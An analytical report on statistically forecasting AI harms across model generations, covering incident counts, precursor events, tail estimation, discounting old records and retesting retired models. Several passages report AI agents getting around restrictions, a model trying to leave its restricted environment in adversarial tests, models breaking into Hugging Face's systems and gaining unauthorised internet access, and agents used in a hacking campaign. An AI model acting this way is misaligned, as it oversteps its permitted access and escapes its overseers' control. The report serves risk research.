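A mile of driving is a far better unit for measuring risk than a use of a chatbot, so the robotaxi comparison is hard to extend to other AI, even though robotaxis are AI systems too. A request to translate a sentence and a request to manage a company's servers for a week each count as one use, although only the second could cause a large loss. If people give AI longer and riskier jobs, accidents per use can rise even as the software becomes more reliable at every task.

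Counting accidents also requires defining them. American robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or damage, but no such rule covers AI in general. Records also need enough detail. A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the log doesn't record which of these happened, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can end up far too confident in the software. Most AI incident reports contain much less detail than such a log.

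Heavy use of a technology also provides less information about its risk when every user relies on the same system, because one flaw can affect them all. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but a flawed update can affect every robotaxi in a fleet on the same day unless the company releases it in stages. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards works on every copy. Waymo's confidence intervals rest on the assumption that its crashes are independent, which is reasonable so far but would be wrong if one flaw caused crashes across the fleet.

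A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation matters. If the correlation between any two uses is r, then n uses carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose that uses of one model have a correlation of only 0.001 because they share its flaws. A million uses then reveal as much about how often AI systems of that kind fail as 1,000 independent uses would, and a billion uses reveal hardly any more. An analyst would learn more from a second model than from another billion uses of the first.

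Buxton's law fits AI better than hip implants. A developer can answer almost any bad evaluation by pointing to a newer model, and will often be right that the results are out of date. Some harms may also appear late, as they did with the ASR. If an AI system writes a subtle flaw into a bank's software, criminals may not find it until several newer models have been released. A developer can withdraw a closed model far more easily than a surgeon can replace a hip, but withdrawing the model does not remove the code it has already written.

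Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in the shape of its risk, because large accidents are few and one disaster may cost more than all the others combined. The comparison is discouraging because nuclear researchers had advantages that AI analysts lack. Most reactors belong to the same generation and run for decades, and an accident at one is hard to attribute to anything else. Even so, the first search for a change in accident severity found none after more than 30 years, and the second produced a result that better data may overturn.

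The lesson of the 737 MAX applies where AI takes on work that people have long done. Hospitals know roughly how often doctors misread scans, and power companies know how often their operators cause blackouts. Compared with those rates, two or three similar failures in a short period could be enough to raise an alarm. For harms that only AI makes possible, an analyst would have no normal rate to compare the first two accidents with.

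## Do smaller incidents and tests reveal a change sooner?

Smaller incidents and tests can reveal a change within weeks because they are far more common than disasters. But they mainly measure how often AI fails or people misuse it. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster also has to know what share of these failures and misuses could become catastrophes, and that share may differ for each generation of models.

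A *precursor* is a smaller incident, near miss or test failure thought to share causes with large-harm events. For example, a break-in at one company may be a precursor of an attack that shuts down a hundred companies.

### Why frequent events shorten the delay

Suppose that some kind of incident happens 80 times a year and the rate doubles to 160. If incidents occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly k of them in t years is

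(λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Dividing this probability at the new rate by the same probability at the old rate leaves 2^k × e^(−80t). The logarithm of that ratio is the score in favour of a doubling:

score = k × ln(2) − 80t

Each incident adds 0.69 nats and each week that passes subtracts 1.54. After the rate has doubled, there are 160 incidents a year on average, so the evidence grows by

160 × 0.693 − 80 = 30.9 nats a year

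The evidence grows by 30.9 nats a year, so it passes the usual alarm level of 4.6 nats after 4.6/30.9 = 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. If the rate instead doubles from one incident a year to two, the evidence grows by only 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.39 nats a year, and the delay is about 12 years. About 24 incidents occur during each delay.

| Incidents a year before the change | Delay if the rate doubles | If it rises by 20 percent | If it halves |
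|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 245 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 14 months | 25 years | 3 years |
| 80 | 8 weeks | 3 years | 20 weeks |
| 6,000 | 17 hours | 15 days | 2 days |

An alarm level of 4.6 nats guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 100 incidents. That is a century at one incident a year, but only 15 months at 80 a year. Guaranteeing a century at the higher rate requires raising the level to 9.0 nats, which increases the detection delay from eight weeks to 15 weeks.

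The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, and automated attacks often are not. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites in September 2026. Over a few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies. This campaign adds 0.69 nats if it is counted as one incident, but it sets off the alarm by itself if it is counted as 100, even though only one person decided to attack. If 80 incidents a year came from eight campaigns with ten victims each, a doubling would take about 18 months to detect.

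### Three recent streams

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list compiled by the newsletter writer Daniel Miessler, covers cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did. It has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Each entry is one operation publicly described by an AI company, security firm, government or news outlet. The list includes scams with faked video calls as well as break-ins. Miessler grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and only suspected in 33. Only 57 of the 289 entries have sources from two or more independent publishers. When he announced the list in November, Miessler said it had taken a few weeks to build and certainly contained omissions and errors (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026).

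The 2026 figure corresponds to about 200 attacks a year, 2.5 times the 2025 total. A test for a rise of that size would raise an alarm in less than four weeks. However, the yearly count grew more than fivefold in 2024 and tripled in 2025, so an analyst who treats 80 a year as a stable baseline would get an alarm even if the existing trend had just continued. On these figures, growth has slowed, although late reports may still raise the 2026 total.

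The share of cases on the list in which AI ran at least part of the attack is better evidence of a change. It rose from none of the 27 cases in 2024 to 13 of 80 (16 percent) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45 percent) in 2026. More reporting would not raise the share that much in a year unless security firms and journalists had also become more eager to write about autonomous attacks.

The second stream is the surge in disclosures of serious software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), cited earlier, reported that June disclosures from 21 organisations were more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Organisations revise their severity ratings after publication, so a later update (Epoch AI, 2026) raised the June figure to about 1,550 and the previous record from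 roughly 440 to 490, which lowered the multiple to just over 3. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the previous record.

The size of the jump also depends on whose disclosures are included. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that publishes entries in the main public register, and counts a flaw as serious if it scores at least 7 out of 10 for severity. This broader count found 4,125 serious flaws in June, only 1.4 times as many as in March, the highest month before the announcement. By November the monthly count had reached 7,995, or 2.7 times the March figure. The share of serious flaws rated critical, the most severe category, barely changed, from 20 percent in 2025 to 21 percent from June to November 2026.

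The third stream comes largely from AI companies' own systems. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around restrictions. The incidents happened in testing and in the real world, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Mills relied on anonymous sources, and some incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave.

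This count has no published denominator. Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small failure rate can produce many incidents. In one set of adversarial tests, an Anthropic model tried to leave its restricted environment in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, doubling the number of runs from 200,000 to 400,000 would raise the number of incidents from 3,000 to 6,000 with no change in the model. The count also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore calculates expected failures under three definitions. The strictest includes only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes gibberish.

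### More incidents or more reporting?

If the share of incidents that people report doubles, the recorded number rises as much as if the incidents themselves had doubled. Collecting more reports does not show which of the two happened. For example, the Linux project gained the authority to register its own flaws in February 2024 and began listing thousands of routine bug fixes. Epoch AI warns that this raised the totals for 2024 and 2025.

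Some agent incidents may also have come to light because people were looking harder after an earlier one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI then began a broader review. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems.

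Incidents can go unnoticed for months even when there are millions of records to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched for tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company found four cases. One happened in January, but nobody noticed it until August. That delay was longer than the three to four months that each recent generation of AI lasted, counting only generations that Epoch's index can reliably tell apart.

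The surge in software flaws found is similarly ambiguous, because defenders were suddenly spending much more to find them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the effort. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

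Standard tests largely avoid this problem, because testers can give every model the same task and a similar budget. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence for a sudden improvement is therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them, although the disclosure figures are more dramatic.

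### From failed tests to rare failures

Tests are especially useful when an era is short, because a developer can run them before releasing a model. But a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions a day, so testing may miss the worst failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small set of queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. A language model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses 9,999 times may still produce a harmful answer on the next attempt. Every query therefore has a failure probability, p, which a tester can estimate even if no failure has occurred. The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these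 scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending that line to the size of the larger set gives the forecast.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 probability of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore fail about one time in 60. A tester who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

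Jones and colleagues tried the method on four Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

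The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. One reason for these large errors is that each forecast depends on only ten scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that such methods always rely on a small effective sample of extreme observations, even when the full dataset is large.

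Estimating the failure probabilities also takes a lot of computation, and Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a substitute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth as much. This method takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no altered copy and instead concentrate their sampling on unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

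Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent change of wording can greatly raise a model's probability of failure. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Their forecasts for unseen wordings were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They used a random 30 percent of 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70 percent, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

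Extrapolation becomes unreliable when deployment includes a rare type of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If one prompt in 100 million is unusually dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no forecaster can correct it if a model's behaviour on those prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the dangerous ones.

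Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The method helps only with types of failure that the trainers can sample, and a new generation of AI may attract users and attackers who ask for things nobody has thought to test.

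### From incidents to catastrophes

All these methods estimate how likely a model is to give a bad answer, and a bad answer is usually a long way from 50 deaths. The missing step is the share of incidents that become large-harm events:

large-harm events a year = incidents a year × share that become large

If there are 80 incidents a year and one in 1,000 causes large harm, a large-harm event would happen about every 12 years on average. If incidents double and the share that cause large harm stays the same, the rate of large harms also doubles. If the next generation of models also raises that share tenfold, the rate of large harms rises twentyfold, while the incident count still only doubles.

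An analyst can't learn the new share of incidents that cause large harm from the incidents alone. Suppose a year passes with 160 incidents and no large-harm event. The 95 percent upper bound on the share is 3/160, or about one in 53. Multiplying that by 160 incidents gives an upper bound of 3 large-harm events a year, the same bound an analyst would get without counting incidents, because the number of incidents cancels out.

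Detecting a change in the share of incidents that cause large harm takes as long as detecting a change in large harms directly. If the share doubled from one in 1,000 to one in 500, an analyst would need about 24 large-harm events to detect the change, or about 12,000 incidents. At 160 incidents a year, that would take 75 years.

A change could be detected sooner if one power law covered small and large losses alike. Incidents that cost more than $1 million would then have the same tail index as those that cost more than $1 billion, and at 80 a year, the 15 needed to detect a halved index would occur in about ten weeks. The estimated share of billion-dollar losses would still be rough. If 80 such incidents gave an index of 1, its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.78 to 1.22, and anywhere from one in 220 to one in 4,600 of them could be expected to exceed $1 billion. The analyst also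 couldn't check whether the power law extends that far without observing some billion-dollar losses.

Smaller incidents probably often fail to reveal a change in catastrophe risk. If the disputed finding about nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island holds, someone who watched only the typical accident would have missed the heavier tail of extreme accidents. Small and large AI harms may also have different causes. A criminal who breaks into 100 companies for money has different aims from someone who wants to cut off a city's electricity, and may never acquire the knowledge or access needed to do that.

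People also respond to precursors, which can change the share again. Defenders fix the flaws that an attack exposes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after the agent incidents. After a wave of minor incidents, large harms could therefore be rarer than the old ratio predicts.

Precursors are most useful when someone understands the steps between a near miss and a disaster. Nuclear engineers can estimate from a plant's design how likely a failed pump was to lead to core damage, because they know which other safety systems would also have had to fail. A cybersecurity team could do something similar for one hospital network. Nobody has identified the steps this well for AI harms in general, and each new model may remove a step that used to stop attackers.

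### Dating the change

Smaller incidents are much better at showing that AI capability or people's exposure to it has changed, and roughly when. Sometimes one is enough. The Hugging Face break-in showed that by July 2026, AI agents could penetrate a real company's systems without a person directing the attack. The September campaign against 1,200 websites showed that such attacks had also become cheap. According to Forlini, the hacker spent only about $5,000 on AI, or $50 per successful breach.

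Records of frequent events can also narrow down when a regime began. Across all organisations, disclosures of serious flaws rose from 1,905 in February 2026 to 2,926 in March and 4,125 in June. Epoch AI's data date each flaw by its publication, which can come later than its discovery, and Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview before the April announcement. The rise therefore probably began in early spring, whether better models or more spending caused it.

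An analyst who later studies a few large cyberattacks could use that date to separate the old regime from the new one. But the date applies only to cybersecurity. The flaw disclosures are not evidence that the risk from AI in hospitals changed in the same months.

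## What evidence stays usable after a regime has ended?

An analyst can still use evidence from a past regime, but even a very long record may help estimate the new tail index no more than a few new events would. Knowledge of why accidents happened and how slowly people reacted tends to stay useful longer than estimates of accident frequency or severity.

### Keeping everything or starting again

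Suppose an old regime with a tail index of 1 produced 50 large events. The index then fell to 0.5, and the new regime has produced five large events. An analyst who pools all 55 will typically estimate an index of about 0.92, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.16, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The analyst would expect 1.5 percent of large events to kill more than 5,000 people, but the true share is 10 percent. A longer record from the old regime would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

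Discarding the old events avoids that mistake but leaves very little data, and none on the first day of the new regime. If the five new events give an estimate of 0.5, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.16 to 1.02, so the share of large events that kill more than 5,000 people could be anywhere from 1 to 47 percent. The analyst cannot rule out that the index is still 1.

Which approach is worse depends on the size of the change. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that forecasters can sometimes do better by including data from before a change, because the old data reduce random error even though they add bias. If the index in the example had fallen only to 0.9, the pooled estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the five new events alone. After a fall to 0.5, the pooled estimate is typically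 wrong by a factor of 1.9, so using only the new events is better. To choose correctly, the analyst would need to know how much the index had changed, which is still unknown.

### Discounting the old record

In 2000, the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a compromise called the power prior. The likelihood of a record is the probability of observing it, calculated for each possible value of the tail index. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old record to a power w between 0 and 1, then combines the result with the unmodified likelihood of the new events. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that w = 0 discards the old data and w = 1 is ordinary pooling.

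For a power-law tail, each old event simply counts as a fraction w of an event. With n new events and N old ones, the estimate is

a = (n + wN) / (S + wS_old)

where S and S_old are the sums of ln(X/x_min) over the new and old events. If w = 0.1, the 50 old events count as five, and the typical estimate in the example is 0.67. That is closer to the truth than 0.92, and less erratic than an estimate from five events.

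Nobody had a general formula for the best power until Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived one. When only one quantity is unknown, such as the tail index, it is

w = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

Here D measures how different the regimes are. It is the average evidence, in nats, that one old event gives for the old tail over the new one. The old record is then worth wN new events. As N grows, this approaches 1/(2D) and rises no further. The table applies the formula to an old index of 1:

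| New tail index | Best power for 50 old events | New events they are worth | Limit for any old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 33 | 93 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If the index has halved, a thousand old events provide no more evidence than about three new ones. The derivation assumes the borrowed evidence amounts to many events, so the smallest figures are approximate.

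Trusting the old data too much hurts predictions far more than ignoring them. In one of Reznik's examples, an outcome had a 30 percent chance in 1,000 old observations and has a 50 percent chance in 4,096 new ones. An analyst who predicts the new observations one by one, updating after each, loses 67 nats of accuracy by giving the old data full weight. The loss falls to 3.2 nats with the best choice of weight, but it is only about 3.9 with no old data.

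The exact power matters less. Doubling it from its best value loses about 0.15 nats when one quantity is unknown, so a rough estimate of D is good enough. Reznik also finds that discounting every old event works better than keeping a few at full weight, because the full record gives a more precise estimate of the old index. If the new regime itself stays the same, the analyst does not need to lower w as new events arrive, because they gradually outweigh the old ones.

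Analysts can rarely avoid guessing D by estimating w from the data. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) considered an analyst who starts by treating every power w from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Even if the old and new data agree perfectly and both records are infinitely long, the analyst's mean estimate of w rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. Data from two real drug trials with almost identical risk ratios, 1.16 and 1.17, barely changed the estimate.

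Conflict between the records is only slightly more informative. When the old estimate was three standard errors away from a perfectly measured new value, the most plausible power was about 0.1, but many other values remained plausible. This is because the analyst is trying to learn how much data sets differ from one another and has only two, so even a thousand more events from the same two regimes would still provide only one comparison.

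*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes a variant in which the analyst calculates w from how well the old and new data agree. This works better when the new record is long, because a short one, such as the five events in the example, can fit both an unchanged index and a halved one.

### Pooling several past regimes

An analyst with records from many past regimes can estimate how much regimes usually differ. *Partial pooling* uses that estimate to fit all the regimes together. The analyst assumes that each regime has its own tail index, drawn from a common distribution, so a regime's estimate depends more on the other regimes' data when it has few events of its own.

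Suppose there have been ten regimes with five large events each, and the natural logarithm of the tail index varies between regimes with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five events measure one regime's log index with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The average over the ten regimes therefore has a standard error of

√((0.3² + 1/5) / 10) = 0.17

The next regime will differ from that average too, so the standard deviation of a forecast for it is

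√(0.3² + 0.17²) = 0.35

With 95 percent confidence, this puts the next index within a factor of about two of the average, or between about 0.5 and 2 if the average is 1. Across that range, between one in ten and one in 10,000 large events would kill more than 5,000 people. That is a very wide range, but the analyst has it before the new regime has produced any events.

Unlimited data on the ten old regimes would only reduce the forecast's standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.31, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between regimes, which a better record of the past cannot remove. In the example, the 50 old events provide about as much information as eight new ones. Even infinitely many well-measured regimes would provide only as much as 1/0.3², or about 11, new events. Reznik's formula gives the same kind of limit for a single old regime.

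Once the new regime has produced five events, the analyst can combine them with the forecast by partial pooling. The new events get 37 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate of the index is accurate to within a factor of about 1.7, compared with 2.4 for an estimate from the five events alone. But if the five events suggest an index of 0.5 and the past average is 1, the combined estimate is 0.77. That correction is sensible if the new regime is typical and its first events were unusually severe by chance. If the index is in fact 0.5, the analyst will expect 3 percent of large events to exceed 5,000 deaths when the true share is 10 percent. Partial pooling is therefore least reliable for an unprecedented regime, which may also be the most dangerous one.

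*From priors to performance* describes a partial safeguard. The analyst mixes the forecast from past regimes with a second, very vague one, and the weight shifts towards the vague one if the new data look unlike the past. A few events can shift the weight only by a limited amount.

The figure of 0.3 is also hard to obtain, because the random error in each regime's estimate, 0.45, is larger than the real difference between regimes. Fifty events like these would be compatible with a true spread anywhere from zero to about 0.9. At 0.9, the forecast for the next regime would be uncertain by a factor of six instead of two. AI does not yet have a record of even 50 such events. At one large event every two years, collecting them would take a century, and because generations of AI overlap, investigators would still have to decide which regime each event belongs to.

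Partial pooling has worked in economics, where data are plentiful. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann applied it to US Treasury bill rates in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004). Their model estimates the size of past changes and the length of each regime, and allows for further changes during the forecast period. It predicted rates better than methods that ignored such changes, especially over long horizons. A forecaster of AI harms could likewise widen a five-year forecast to allow for regimes that have not begun.

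### When the new system seems no worse

Developers often argue that a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use such a belief without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, as ordinary Bayesian inference requires. The assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence can justify, such as 80 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A calculation then considers every full set of probabilities that fits those statements and finds the least favourable conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this conclusion is cautious only relative to those statements and the chosen statistical model. If either is wrong, the conclusion can be too optimistic.

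*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a worked example, with figures that do not come from real cars. A self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor wants to show that it will fail in at most one in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9 percent of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14 percent in winter.

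With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to about 89.9 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that these 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit then levels off, because more winter driving can make the assessor surer that the car is safe in winter but cannot remove the 10 percent chance that summer is worse.

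In this example, only the driving conditions change, while the car and its software stay the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A new generation of AI changes the system, and often its users and uses too, so the previous generation's record could be worth less than an eighth as much.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study cases where a system is replaced but its operating conditions stay the same, such as a new emergency shutdown system for the same nuclear reactor. They find that even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse gets overly optimistic results by starting from the same beliefs about it as about the old one, then updating them as it passes tests. This happens even though the method seems cautious.

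A new system can be better than a bad old one and still not be good. Suppose the old system might fail once in ten uses. A new system that bad would soon fail a test, so a long run of successes rules out that failure rate. But a new system that fails once in 10,000 uses would also count as "no worse" than the old one, and it could easily pass several thousand tests. An assessor who reuses beliefs about the old system gives too little weight to this possibility.

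In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 uses, and the new system then passes 100,000 tests. Applying the assessor's beliefs about the old system to the new one gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 per 100,000. The conservative estimate is 2.6 per 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, and 11.4 per 100,000 if the assessor is only 90 percent confident. At 90 percent confidence, no number of successful tests can bring the estimate below about 8.6 per 100,000.

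A belief that conditions are no worse can also be false. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. The software had worked on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle. Ariane 5 was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. American regulators relied on a similar belief when they cleared the ASR hip.

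Even a long failure-free record can be weak evidence if its tests are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure makes another more likely. At the extreme, a system that works on the first test works on all of them, so 1,000 successes are no stronger evidence than one. An AI model could have a similarly clean record because nobody had yet found the kind of request that makes it fail.

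The claim that a new AI system is "no worse than before" is also easier to defend for how often it fails than for how much damage a failure can do. A developer may be able to show that a new model refuses dangerous requests at least as often as the last one. But if the new model can complete longer and harder tasks, each failure to refuse could cause more harm. The method can therefore carry evidence about failure rates from one generation to the next, but it offers little help in assessing the risk of rare, extreme harm.

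### Modelling severity as a function of capability

If capability makes the tail heavier, an analyst could model that relationship directly and use the events of every regime to estimate it. The simplest version is a straight line:

ln(a) = b₀ + b₁ × capability

A negative b₁ means the tail becomes heavier as capability grows. The capability measure could be a model's score on Epoch AI's index or the length of tasks it can complete. The analyst could also measure exposure, for example by the number of hospitals or power stations that let AI control equipment. A new regime is then a new point on the line.

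Fitting a line across regimes corrects a weakness of partial pooling, which treats the next regime as a random draw from the past. If each of the ten regimes was one step more capable than the last, and each step lowered the tail index by 10 percent, the average of the ten would overestimate the next index by a factor of about 1.8. The fitted line removes that error, but the analyst must also estimate its slope, which adds uncertainty. With 50 events and a spread of 0.3 around the line, the forecast for the next regime is uncertain by a factor of 2.5 instead of two. For a regime ten steps beyond the last one, the factor is six.

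Those figures assume that the line stays straight beyond the data, but it might not. A single new ability could suddenly make the largest attacks much worse, with no sign of this in earlier events. The line's shape also depends on the choice of measure. A tenfold increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others, so a line that is straight when plotted against task length would curve when plotted against difficulty.

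Capability has also grown alongside defences, regulation and the number of users. If better defences held down losses in past regimes, the slope of losses against capability includes their effect. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that defences will keep improving at the same pace. The forecaster could add a separate variable for defences, but would need more events, including some from regimes in which capability and defences did not rise together.

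AI has so far had too few large-harm events to fit such a line, and a capability score means little for the five disputed cases, none of which involved a frontier model. An analyst could fit the line to smaller losses, but only by assuming that capability affects small and large losses in the same way.

### What lasts longest

All four methods try to rescue estimates of rates or tails. Other evidence needs less rescuing, because it concerns parts of the world that change more slowly than AI models. The ordering in this table is a judgment:

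| Evidence from a past regime | What it depends on | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of failure | How a system works and how people use it | A redesign that removes the cause |
| Weaknesses in infrastructure | Equipment that owners replace over years or decades | Repair or replacement |
| Response times | Laws, staffing and habits in organisations | New procedures or automated responses |
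| Failure rates | A particular model, its safeguards and its users | Almost any new model or use |
| Tail index | All of the above, plus attackers' aims | A large change in any of them |

One well-investigated accident can reveal a cause, but estimating an accident rate takes many accidents. Engineers learned from Ariane 5 that software can be safe on one rocket and unsafe on another, without needing to know how often rockets fail. Similarly, the lesson of the first 737 MAX crash applies to any aircraft whose software relies on a single sensor, even if its accident rate is different.

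Weaknesses in infrastructure can outlast many generations of AI. If an attack reveals that a hundred hospitals depend on one supplier's software, they will probably still depend on it when the next model comes out. A forecaster can then use the old attack to help estimate how far a new one could spread, even if the attackers use a different model.

Estimates of how long defenders take to respond may stay usable after a regime ends, but whether that response is fast enough can change quickly. An organisation that needs three days to disconnect its systems may still need three days next year. That is fast enough to stop attackers who need two weeks to spread through its network with an old model, but too slow if they need only six hours with a new one. The forecaster can keep the old estimate of the response time and replace only the estimate of the attack's speed.

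Old records are more useful if they describe the conditions of each event. In their study of operational data, Salako and Muhammad recommend that self-driving cars log the software version, sensor inputs and driving conditions each time a safety monitor makes a decision. Later analysts can then work out whether an intervention was necessary by reconstructing what would have happened without it. They can also select the trips that resemble the conditions they now care about, such as dry city streets at low speed.

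For an AI incident, the equivalent would be the model's version, the instructions it received, the tools it could use, the safeguards in place and the harm that followed. With those details, an analyst could discount some old incidents more than others. Incidents in which a model had access to a company's servers might stay relevant to the next generation of agents, even if those in which a chatbot could only produce text do not.

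### Retesting stored models

Developers can preserve an AI model exactly, which is unusual for a dangerous technology. Reactors age and crashes destroy planes, but a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that its developer can copy and run again years later.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised a report on each retired model, with an analysis of its deployment and an interview with the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

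Outsiders can lose access to a model even if its developer preserves it. In *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. It also retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but all paying users can still use that model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

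OpenAI shut off seventeen model identifiers on 23 October 2026, as Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports. They included versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as well as o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI also shut off versions that customers had adapted. Outside researchers therefore cannot run new tests on o1 through OpenAI's service. METR had this problem when it retested earlier models on its new tasks. Open-weight models can still be tested as long as somebody keeps a copy.

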